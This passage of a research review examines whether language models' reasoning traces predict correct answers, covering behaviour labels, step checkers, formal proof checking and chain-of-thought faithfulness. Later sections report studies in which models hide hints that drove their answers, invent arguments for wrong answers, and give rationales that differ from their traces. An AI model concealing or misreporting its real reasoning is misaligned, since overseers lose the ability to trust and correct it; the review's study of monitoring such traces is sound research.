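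The leak seems to have been serious. By the study's definition, a model can be well calibrated and wrong, for example if it has only a weak argument and admits it is guessing. The model expressed doubt in 973 of the wrong text-only traces, yet GPT-4o marked fewer than 20 of all the wrong traces as calibrated. Some of the 973 traces probably began with doubt and ended with too much confidence, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did.

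A supplementary test supports the same conclusion. Nyandwi and colleagues applied the labels to seven frontier models' visible responses to 198 very hard science questions. GPT-4o marked 794 responses as calibrated, and only one of them was wrong. GPT-4o is very unlikely to have sorted the answers this well from the wording alone.

The appendices contain no version in which the judge worked without the true answer. They do contain several other checks, but none of them deals with the leak:

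- Three other judge models mostly agreed with GPT-4o, and a manual check of 120 traces agreed with 95.1% of its labels. Agreement shows that the labels are repeatable, but judges who all know the answer can share the same bias.
- The ranking of behaviours survived when the researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels at random. A leak doesn't add random errors, though. It pushes the labels towards the truth.
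- GPT-4o rarely marked calibration present in "lucky guesses", where the answer was right but the reasoning was bad (3.4% of text-only cases). So the label means more than "right answer". It seems to mean something like "right answer with sound reasoning", which an overseer still can't establish without the answer.

Nyandwi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the calibration label from a small Qwen model's internal states, with an AUROC of 0.78. The probe didn't have access to the true answer, but it learned from labels made by a judge that did. They tested it against those labels, not against whether the answers were right.

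The within-question results seem to have the same problem. Reasoning and ordinary versions of a small Qwen model answered 250 mathematics problems eight times each. On the same question, traces marked as calibrated were right more often than other traces, by 31 percentage points for the reasoning version and 52 for the ordinary one. But the paper doesn't describe a separate labeling process for these traces.

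For a simple answer-blind test, researchers could remove the true answer and the question about correctness from the prompt, label the same traces again, and recompute the Lift. Part of the association would probably remain, since a judge model can recognize some overconfident arguments without being given the answer. Until someone runs this test, an overseer can learn almost nothing from the 99.6% about how well the label would work in practice.

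The leak should matter less for behaviours that are obvious in the text. A judge can recognise self-correction from a phrase such as "that's not correct", whatever the true answer is. The finding that self-correction and doubt are weak signals is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that calibration and knowledge alignment are strong ones.

Prompting a model to express doubt can lower its accuracy. In a small experiment on 500 mathematics problems, a small Qwen reasoning model got 84.8% right with no special instructions and 80.2% when told to express doubt at every step. Instructions to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the right framework and notice missing information raised accuracy to 90.6%. But the share of traces labeled as calibrated rose only from 58.6% to 62.0%, so better calibration may not explain the gain.

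### Problem-solving episodes

Another way to describe a trace is by the order of its activities. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people solving mathematics problems aloud. The scheme divides the work into episodes such as reading, analyzing, exploring and verifying, and the paper adds a category for stating the answer, for a total of eight. GPT-5 assigned every sentence of a trace to one of these categories, and matched human labels on 86% of 7,067 sentences.

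They then used 500 traces from five models to relate the episodes to correctness. The features were the share of text in each episode, the number of moves from each episode to every other, and some measures of length. The statistical method was a version of LASSO for yes-or-no outcomes. These were some of the larger weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Exploring, then commenting on progress | +0.41 |
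| Exploring, then analyzing | +0.31 |
| Share of text spent verifying | +0.21 |
| Total length | −0.36 |
| Exploring, then answering | −0.41 |
| Exploring, then verifying | −0.45 |
| Share of text spent exploring | −0.54 |

If a feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same, the predicted odds of a right answer change by a factor of *e* raised to that feature's weight. This factor is *e*^−0.54, or 0.58, for exploring and about 1.5 for moves from exploring to commenting on progress.

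It makes sense that a model does better when it tries out an idea and then steps back to think than when it tries one out and immediately answers. But the study reports no AUROC or accuracy for these predictions, and no test on held-out traces. With 500 traces and about 75 features, 50 of which kept a nonzero weight, some of the pattern is likely to be noise. Li and colleagues also pooled different problems, and hard problems may cause both more exploring and more errors. They call the analysis a diagnostic case study, and it is best used as a source of ideas for scores that still need to be tested.

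Li and colleagues also compare their scheme with a finer one, published in 2025 by Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues, which identifies specific reasoning behaviours using 28 cognitive elements in four groups. A finer scheme can separate behaviours that an episode combines, but it also gives researchers more features to test, which makes it more likely that one will fit the data by chance.

### Thought trees for code

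In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) tested their predictions on held-out traces. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on programming tasks that included predicting a function's output, filling in missing code and translating code into another language. They also made harder tasks by chaining two or three easy ones, feeding each program's output into the next.

A program split each trace into short segments. A language model then attached each segment to an earlier one as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing, to form a tree. Fang and colleagues used the tree and the text to compute more than 50 features, such as the tree's depth, the number of branches and the variety of the vocabulary. They trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many simple decision trees, on 80% of the single-task traces. They tested it on the remaining single-task traces and on traces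 from chained tasks.

Its accuracy ranged from 65% to 89%, which sounds good until it is compared with always guessing the more common outcome. The table makes this comparison for two of the benchmarks, using each model's overall accuracy. (The classifiers were tested on only some of the traces, so the exact baselines may differ by a few points.)

| | Model's answers right | Always guessing the more common outcome | Classifier |
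|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting output, DeepSeek-R1, single tasks | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| Predicting output, DeepSeek-R1, chains of three | 79% | 79% | 73% |
| Predicting output, QwQ, single tasks | 83% | 83% | 89% |
| Predicting output, QwQ, chains of three | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| Filling in code, DeepSeek-R1, single tasks | 69% | 69% | 79% |
| Filling in code, DeepSeek-R1, chains of three | 16% | 84% | 81% |
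| Filling in code, QwQ, single tasks | 49% | 51% | 79% |
| Filling in code, QwQ, chains of three | 9% | 91% | 71% |

The classifier clearly detected a signal in QwQ's traces on single fill-in tasks, where its accuracy was 79%, compared with 51% for guessing. In half of the rows, though, it did worse than guessing. Its scores may still have been useful there, because a classifier can rank answers well even if its cut-off is in the wrong place. AUROC would have shown whether it did, but the study reports only accuracy and, for one variant, F1.

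The variant that Fang and colleagues trained on single and chained tasks together shows that accuracy can be misleading. It was 94% accurate on DeepSeek-R1's single output-prediction tasks, but its F1 for wrong answers there was 0.00, meaning it caught none of them.

They compared all the features with nine measures of length. Length alone did much worse in several cases, including QwQ's chained fill-in tasks, so the other features improved the predictions. But length and word count were still among the most important features for both models on the output-prediction and fill-in tasks. For DeepSeek-R1's translations, one of the most important features was whether the task involved Fortran. DeepSeek-R1 got 94% of the single Java-to-C translations right and 58% of the Java-to-Fortran ones, so this feature could make the classifier more accurate without measuring anything about the reasoning.

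Fang and colleagues also had the models redo suspicious answers. On single output-prediction tasks, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 16 of 20 answers, but on chains of three it corrected only 10 of 66. The researchers retried only answers they already knew were wrong. An overseer wouldn't know which answers were wrong, and would also retry some right ones that the model might then get wrong.

### What carries over between models

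The most common sign of a wrong answer across these studies is trouble finding a path to the answer. It appears as abandoned steps in the study by Feng and colleagues, as time spent exploring in the episode study, and as large trees with many segments in the programming study. These may all be measurements of the same thing. The evidence is strongest for abandoned steps, because it covers ten models and two subjects and controls for the question. Longer traces are also associated with wrong answers in all three studies, though Feng and colleagues found exceptions.

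Checking depends much more on a model's style. Claude 3.7 showed the opposite result for reviewing in mathematics, and Li and colleagues found that verification made up 56% of Qwen3-32B's text on grade-school problems but only 11% on competition problems. For DeepSeek-R1, the shares were 8% and 10%. A score that rewarded verification would therefore favor Qwen's traces on easy problems, even though its habit of checking may be unrelated to which answers are right.

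How some features relate to correctness depends on the task. More discussion of the code was associated with right answers when the models had to predict a program's output, but with wrong answers when they had to translate code, perhaps because the model kept describing the original program instead of writing the new one.

These features are also of little use for deciding which model to trust. When Feng and colleagues compared the ten models' averages, neither length nor reviewing was consistently related to accuracy. Models with lower Failed-Step Fractions tended to be more accurate, mainly on the science questions, but ten models is a small sample. A model can also copy another's structure. Li and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output divided its text among the eight episodes much as DeepSeek-R1 did, despite being hundreds of times smaller.

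An overseer also needs the full trace to use most of these scores. In the open traces that Li and colleagues studied, exploring took up 9% to 14% of the text, compared with less than 1% in the visible answers of three commercial reasoning models with hidden traces. Such an answer would have a Failed-Step Fraction close to zero, however many dead ends the hidden trace contained.

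## Checking whether the steps are true and support the answer

A trace with no hedges or abandoned steps can still depend on a false claim. The scores described so far mostly measure how reasoning looks. A checker can catch a false claim only by comparing the trace with the question, the source material or the rules of arithmetic.

### Early evidence from GPT-3

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested four early language models, mostly on questions about supplied text. One question asked how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, wrote that the manga is "Seito Shokun!", that it has 64 chapters, and that the answer is 64. The rationale supports the answer, but the text gave the number 24 for that manga and 64 for a different one.

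Ye and Durrett checked whether each rationale supported the model's answer and whether it agreed with the text. These are InstructGPT's results on two of the tasks.

| | Invented puzzles | Questions on several paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| Rationale supports the answer | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Rationale agrees with the text | 51.6% | 79.6% |
| Support matches correctness | 57.2% | 68.4% |
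| Agreement with the text matches correctness | 89.6% | 80.0% |

The last two rows show how often a good rationale came with a right answer or a bad one with a wrong answer. Assuming that every answer was right would score 54.8% and 62.0%, so whether a rationale supported its answer was only slightly informative. Nearly all the rationales supported their answers, including the wrong answers. Whether a rationale agreed with the text was much more informative.

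For Meta's OPT, though, a rationale that agreed with the text was not a reliable sign of a right answer. When OPT wrote its rationale before its answer to the puzzles, 77% of the rationales agreed with the text but only 30% of the answers were right. It often stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

Ye and Durrett automated the check by measuring word overlap. For each sentence of a rationale, a program finds the paragraph that contains the largest share of the sentence's words, and that share is the sentence's score. The rationale gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, because one false sentence makes the rationale false. For example, if a rationale has two sentences and the best-matching paragraphs contain 90% of the words in one and 50% of the words in the other, the rationale scores 0.5.

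The gains were larger where the check could be more exact. In the puzzles, a program could match whole sentences, so the researchers took the first of InstructGPT's top five answers whose rationale agreed with the text. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a correction based on the model's probabilities alone reached 65.4%, and adding word overlap raised this to 68.5%. On the paragraph questions, they averaged accuracy over a range of cut-offs, from answering only the questions where confidence was highest to answering all of them. Adding word overlap raised that average from 64.4% to 68.8%. Word overlap is a crude measure, since replacing 24 with 64 in the manga example changes only one word.

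### Combining marks for each step

A language model can now read a reasoning trace and estimate how likely each step is to be sound. Researchers usually combine these estimates into one score by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Fifty steps at 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Nine steps at 0.98 and one at 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

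Multiplying the steps' probabilities of being sound gives the probability that the whole chain is sound, provided errors are independent (an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another). For ten steps that are each 98% likely to be sound, that is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

But errors tend to occur together. A model that misreads the question may get most of its steps wrong, and one false result can spoil every step that uses it. Suppose 90% of traces have no errors, and in the other 10% each step has an independent 80% chance of being sound. The average step is then 98% likely to be sound (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the chance that all ten are sound is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 91%. With the same 98% average, that chance would be 98% if errors always occurred together, which equals the minimum of the step probabilities, and 80% if no trace had more than one error. Multiplying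 the step probabilities gives about 82%, which is close to the most pessimistic case.

The position of a step matters too. Annotators for *Hard2Verify* (2025) spent more than 500 hours marking the steps of models' solutions to very hard math problems. The solutions tended to begin correctly and go wrong after a few steps.

One remedy is to estimate how likely each step is to be sound, given that all the earlier ones are. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole chain is sound, without assuming that the steps are independent. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trains a checker using this approach. In its two worked examples, the checker's scores stayed high until the first error, then dropped and stayed low. An older method sometimes gave high scores to steps after a fatal error.

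The checker's mistakes also accumulate over longer traces. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and these false alarms are independent, it will flag at least one step in 18% of sound ten-step traces and 64% of sound fifty-step ones. A rule that rejects any trace with a flagged step would therefore reject sound traces more often the longer they are.

### How well checkers find errors

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test on difficult material in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions in numbered steps. Physicists and two language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight different models then separately checked the solutions for errors without seeing the correct answers.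 Five of the eight are listed below.

| Checker | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 8% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash caught the most errors only because it flagged almost everything. ProcessBench, a common test for step checkers, combines accuracy on flawed traces with accuracy on sound ones so that a checker can't score well by flagging everything (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026).

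Fable 5's verdicts would be valuable to an overseer, because about 45% of all the traces contained an error but only roughly 19% of those it passed did. Finding the exact error was much harder. On average, the eight checkers flagged the trace and named the right step in only 26% of flawed traces. People also found this hard, and in a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time.

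Giving the checkers the correct answer raised their average accuracy (the mean of the two columns in the table) from 0.64 to 0.80. To see why, Yeadon and colleagues took traces with wrong answers and told seven of the checkers that those answers were correct. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these traces when it had no answer to compare with, and 19% when it was told the wrong answers were correct. Checkers had originally found the exact false step in 177 cases, but they passed the trace in 98 of these (55%) after being told its answer was correct.

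Conversely, when the researchers paired sound traces with a wrong answer labelled as correct, the flag rate rose by 58 percentage points, and the checker blamed a step inside the reasoning in 83% of the newly flagged cases. A checker may therefore criticise a particular step in detail only because it disagrees with the conclusion. This makes the leak in the behaviour study by Nyandwi and colleagues, whose judge had the true answers, look more serious.

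Newer models may locate errors better. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked errors in traces that had ended in wrong answers, without seeing the correct answers. A second OpenAI model confirmed 42 of the 48 locations it audited. But the audit covered only places that GPT-6 Astra had marked, so it doesn't measure how often the model misses errors or flags them in sound traces. The two models could also make the same mistakes.

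### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In the physics study, 24 of the 154 right answers (16%) came with a false step, so even a perfect step checker would have rejected them. Most of the false steps did no harm. Eight were errors the model corrected or parts of explorations it abandoned, seven were side remarks, and seven were slips too small to affect the answer. In the other two traces, the false step left the conclusion unsupported.

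One of those two asked whether fitting a mute to a violin bridge would raise or lower a particular frequency. The model answered that the frequency would fall because the *amplitude* falls. The frequency does fall, but the correct reason is that the mute adds mass.

All 83 traces with wrong answers contained a false step. If a checker could find every false step, predicting a wrong answer whenever a trace contains one would therefore have an AUROC of 0.92 here. The checkers' accuracy is the more serious limit.

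Other estimates of how often faulty reasoning leads to right answers differ because they count different faults. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), human annotators gave very low marks to the reasoning behind 66 of 996 right answers (6.6%). Their marks depended on how many standard steps a trace covered, so an unusual but valid method could also lose points.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to look for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions to hard mathematics and science problems. One such shortcut is guessing an answer and checking only that it fits some of the conditions. The share of right answers that used a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

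These shares don't show whether a shortcut is a warning sign, because wrong answers may use shortcuts just as often. The study's figures do allow that comparison:

| | Right when using a shortcut | Right otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 14% |

For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the label barely predicted whether the answer was right. For the other three models, answers reached through shortcuts were right about half as often as other answers, although models also take more shortcuts on harder problems.

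The definition explains some of this. In one example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so multiplying the primes proves the answer, and an overseer would have no reason to mark the solution down.

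The labels are also noisy. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. The reported shortcut rates are therefore lower bounds only where shortcuts are common, though Ren and colleagues call all of them lower bounds. If 10% of solutions used a shortcut, a panel with these error rates would flag about 21%.

### A well-formed argument from a false premise

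Checking facts is expensive, so it is tempting to check only whether the text has the form of a good argument. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, do this using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which evidence supports a claim by way of a warrant (the reason the evidence counts). A small classifier gives each sentence of a trace any of eight labels, including claim, evidence, warrant, hedge and self-monitoring. The score is

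> TRACE = 0.7 × sentence score + 0.3 × transition score

A plain claim scores 1, a hedged claim scores 0.5, and a sentence that only monitors progress scores 0. The trace's sentence score is the average of these scores. The transition score starts at 0.5 and rises if good transitions, such as from evidence to a claim, outnumber bad ones, such as from self-monitoring to a hedge.

Kim and Yang averaged TRACE scores for each of seven models on each of 39 benchmarks, and the 273 averages had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, partly because they tried many lists of good and bad moves and kept those with the highest correlation, apparently on the same data. The averages also largely reflect how difficult the benchmarks are. On the two AIME mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-R1 was right 92% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32%, yet their TRACE scores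 were 0.581 and 0.582. Among individual answers, right ones scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than wrong ones, depending on the field.

The clearest failure case is a chemistry question about whether oxygen is a weaker or stronger oxidant in basic solutions, and whether it reacts faster or slower in acidic ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly used the standard voltages to show that oxygen is weaker in basic solutions. It then argued that oxygen must react faster in acid because acids supply protons and protons speed up its reactions. The premise about speed is false, and the right answer was "slower". The trace still got a sentence score of 0.90 and a transition score of 0.76, for a total of 0.86. When Claude double-checked its work, it rechecked the voltages, which were right, and repeated the false premise.

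In the opposite case, GPT-oss-20B correctly diagnosed a patient's psychiatric disorder, but its trace was full of phrases like "could be" and "so likely" and scored 0.42. Kim and Yang acknowledge that TRACE measures structure, not factual correctness. When they trained a small model to maximize only TRACE and length, it learned to write well-structured but irrelevant reasoning.

### Traces from the wrong problem

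In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems with up to 15 operations. A program can check every step of a trace for these problems. Some models learned from valid traces, and others from traces swapped between unrelated problems, traces with the first part scrambled, or no traces.

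| Training traces | Right, up to 15 operations | Right, exactly 15 | Right, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 99% | 75% | 44% |
| None | 88% | 25% | 18% |
| Swapped | 82% | 20% | 17% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of familiar problems correctly without ever writing a valid trace. But the model with no traces did slightly better, so the swapped traces apparently contributed nothing. Both models could solve short problems without written steps and failed on longer ones. (Always answering zero would score about 15%.)

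None of the scrambled traces passed the program's check either, yet with 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model was right on 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. So a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it, which is relevant to whether written steps cause answers at all.

Even the model trained only on valid traces wrote more invalid ones as problems got harder. Among its right answers, 0.5% had invalid traces on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct arithmetic and used only quantities defined in the trace. The program could detect the error in these traces only by comparing them with the problem, and the error was usually a step that used the wrong quantity.

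Some of these faults don't change the result. In one problem, two different quantities both equal 21, so a step that adds the wrong one still gets the right sum, but the program counts the trace as invalid.

Validity could still be a good predictor on the hardest problems. At 23 operations, 68% of right answers had valid traces. Almost no wrong answers probably did, because a valid trace has the right inputs and correct arithmetic. If so, the AUROC would be about 0.84, and a valid trace would be strong evidence that the answer is right, though an invalid one would be weaker evidence that it is wrong. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so these percentages are unlikely to hold for current systems.

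### Computer-checked proof

In formal mathematics, valid reasoning guarantees a correct answer. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write theorems and their proofs. *Lecture 14* (Subramanian, 2026) describes how a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs that may come from an untrusted author. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of the author's understanding or confidence.

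Machine checking works even for proofs that nobody could read. *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, reported that an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code was 13 million lines long, and the blogger needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it.

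An overseer still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. A later post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), shows a two-line version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. For example, if someone added the condition that a is larger than c in aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, the theorem would become trivial and have a short proof.

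Such mismatches happen in practice. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

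Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized mathematics, includes a warning that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals. The other checks are more mechanical. In a Lean community discussion (2025), Jason Rute mentioned code that doesn't compile, a changed theorem statement and extra axioms. An extra axiom could assume the result that the proof is supposed to establish.

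### Questions that need judgement

Most questions that call for judgement have no formal statement to prove. For example, the forecaster who gave talks with North Korea a 2% chance cited the short time left and Kim's stance. Both reasons could be true, but no rule derives 2% from them rather than 10%. A checker would have to judge how strongly the reasons support 2%, which is nearly the same task as making the forecast.

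Omissions are also a bigger problem in arguments about the world than in proofs, because a new fact can overturn a good argument, while adding a true premise can't make a valid proof invalid. If the two sides had already agreed on a date in secret, the forecaster's reasons would still be true and the forecast would be badly wrong. Someone who infers from a set of safety experiments that a new AI system is safe could be wrong in the same way, because the conclusion may depend on a test that nobody ran, and checking every written step can't reveal that.

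Automated tools also have trouble with ordinary arguments. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) tested a fallacy classifier on valid arguments that used the same patterns as common fallacies. An appeal to an expert, for instance, can be reasonable or fallacious depending on the expert. Three human annotators confirmed that 53 of the arguments were valid, but the classifier flagged 30 (57%) as fallacies. On the benchmark's own valid examples, the classifier's false-alarm rate was only 17%. It had apparently learned to recognise the patterns but not to distinguish valid uses from fallacious ones.

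A checker can still verify the parts of a judgement that have definite answers, such as quotations, dates and sums. An error in any of these gives an overseer a concrete reason to doubt the judgement. If they are all correct, the overseer still has to decide whether they justify the conclusion.

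## Whether the stated reasoning must be the real reasoning

Even if the steps in a trace are true, they may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The model could choose an answer first and then write a justification for it. If it can argue equally well for either side of a question, its justifications will be as good when it is wrong as when it is right, and no score based on them could predict which answers are right.

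A model's stated reasoning can differ from its real reasoning. For one experiment in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. It learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it made up a case for the wrong answer. In the researchers' illustration, the question is which of four things increases the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish.

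Stated reasoning can predict correctness without being the real reasoning, as long as good reasoning accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. That can happen even if the model always chooses its answer before writing the reasoning, because true answers tend to be easier to defend. To answer No to the reversed question about the Ajay River, Gemini had to make an unreasonable claim about continents. A reader can reject that claim without knowing how the model chose its answer.

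Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always makes up its reasons afterwards. A checker finds no fault with 90% of its justifications for right answers and 40% of those for wrong ones. An answer with a faultless justification then has an 84% chance of being right (0.63 / 0.75), and one with a faulty justification has a 28% chance. None of the justifications describes how the model chose its answer, but an overseer could still use them to judge which answers are likely to be right.

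### Faithful or not, valid or not

Faithfulness and validity can combine in four ways. Three of the examples use the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model uses Pythagoras' theorem and writes down its working | The model adds the legs to get the third side, and writes that down |
| Unfaithful | The model remembers "30", then writes a correct derivation | The model presents a guess as a proof |

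In the last case, Arcuschin and colleagues gave models problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, though it mixed up b and c when writing it down. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n as well. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step an obviously invalid deduction. Its answer, n = 1 only, was still right.

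If a mathematical argument is valid, the overseer can accept the answer whether or not the argument is faithful, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Faithfulness would matter only for predicting the model's other answers. For example, a model that really used Pythagoras' theorem can probably solve the next triangle problem, but a model that just remembered the answer "30" may not be able to.

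Faithfulness matters more once the overseer has found a mistake in the stated reasoning. If the model added the legs and used the result, the perimeter is almost certainly wrong. If it got the answer some other way, as Claude apparently did, the argument still fails, but the mistake is much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning also matters for questions of judgement, where nobody can fully check validity. Suppose a model recommends a supplier and gives three true reasons, but it chose that supplier because the user seemed to like it. The overseer would give the recommendation less weight if they knew this, but they couldn't find it out by checking the three reasons.

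### Planting a cue

Researchers can test for this sort of omission by planting a cue:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether its stated reasoning mentions the cue.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes an early test that Miles Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. They suggested a wrong answer or reordered the options, and these cues changed models' answers without any corresponding change in the stated reasoning.

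Anthropic's 2025 study applied the test to reasoning models. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For a group of more worrying hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19%, respectively. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average, so a long, detailed trace did not indicate that the model had disclosed everything.

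These percentages don't measure how well a trace predicts correctness. Some of the hints were right and some were wrong. A model that copies a right hint without mentioning it gives a right answer with an unfaithful trace, so the accuracy of unfaithful answers depends partly on how many right hints the researchers included.

The test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt the model to reconsider option C and find a good reason for it. The trace would then omit why the model reconsidered C, but it could still give the reason the model chose it.

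Results also depend on the choice of test. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data, so an overseer shouldn't treat any one of these rates as a fixed property of a model.

Overseers who see only the final response may miss cues that the model mentions in its trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how often the trace and the final response diverged over a hint. The rate was 38.7% when the hint was a user's opinion and 72.2% when it was an appeal to consistency, and was not clearly linked to trace length.

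*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found a similar problem by inserting thoughts into the trace, such as "I should avoid Lincoln". The inserted thoughts reliably changed the models' responses, but the models almost never mentioned the extreme ones when explaining those responses. Evidence that a model uses its trace is therefore not evidence that its later rationale is faithful.

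### Contradictions without a cue

Cue tests are artificial, since users don't usually slip the answer into a question. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided this by asking 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions like the two about the Ajay River, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if three things were true:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
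- The model leaned towards Yes or towards No on that type of question in general.
- The question it did worse on was the one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had the lowest, at 0.04%, or two pairs. An earlier version of the study found rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, but many of those contradictions came from ambiguous questions that the researchers later removed.

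The study can't show whether unfaithful text predicts wrong answers, because the researchers used wrong answers to identify the unfaithful pairs. But it shows what models write when they defend a wrong answer. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model changed the facts but not the argument. For instance, it would give a film one release date when answering the first question and a different date when answering the second. A checker with a list of release dates would catch this, which supports the reply that wrong answers are harder to defend.

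In another 18% of the pairs, the model kept its facts the same and changed only the argument, as Gemini did. To catch these, someone would have to notice that the argument is unreasonable or ask the question both ways.

Arcuschin and colleagues examined only correct answers to the Putnam problems, so they couldn't tell whether illogical shortcuts are more common in wrong ones. They conclude that a trace is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one. That seems right for the comparison questions, where a false fact often accompanied the wrong answer. The Putnam results are a reason for caution, though, because the illogical steps there all appeared in correct answers.

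### Cutting or altering the trace

Another way to test faithfulness is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice question sets. They collected 100 traces per question, cut each trace off after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what was left.

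If the model gives the same answer after one sentence of its reasoning as after the whole trace, the later sentences probably didn't affect the answer. To measure this, the researchers plotted the chance of getting the same answer against the share of the trace they kept, and calculated the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that cutting the trace never changed the answer.

| Questions | Truncation score | Right without a trace | Right with a trace |
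|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

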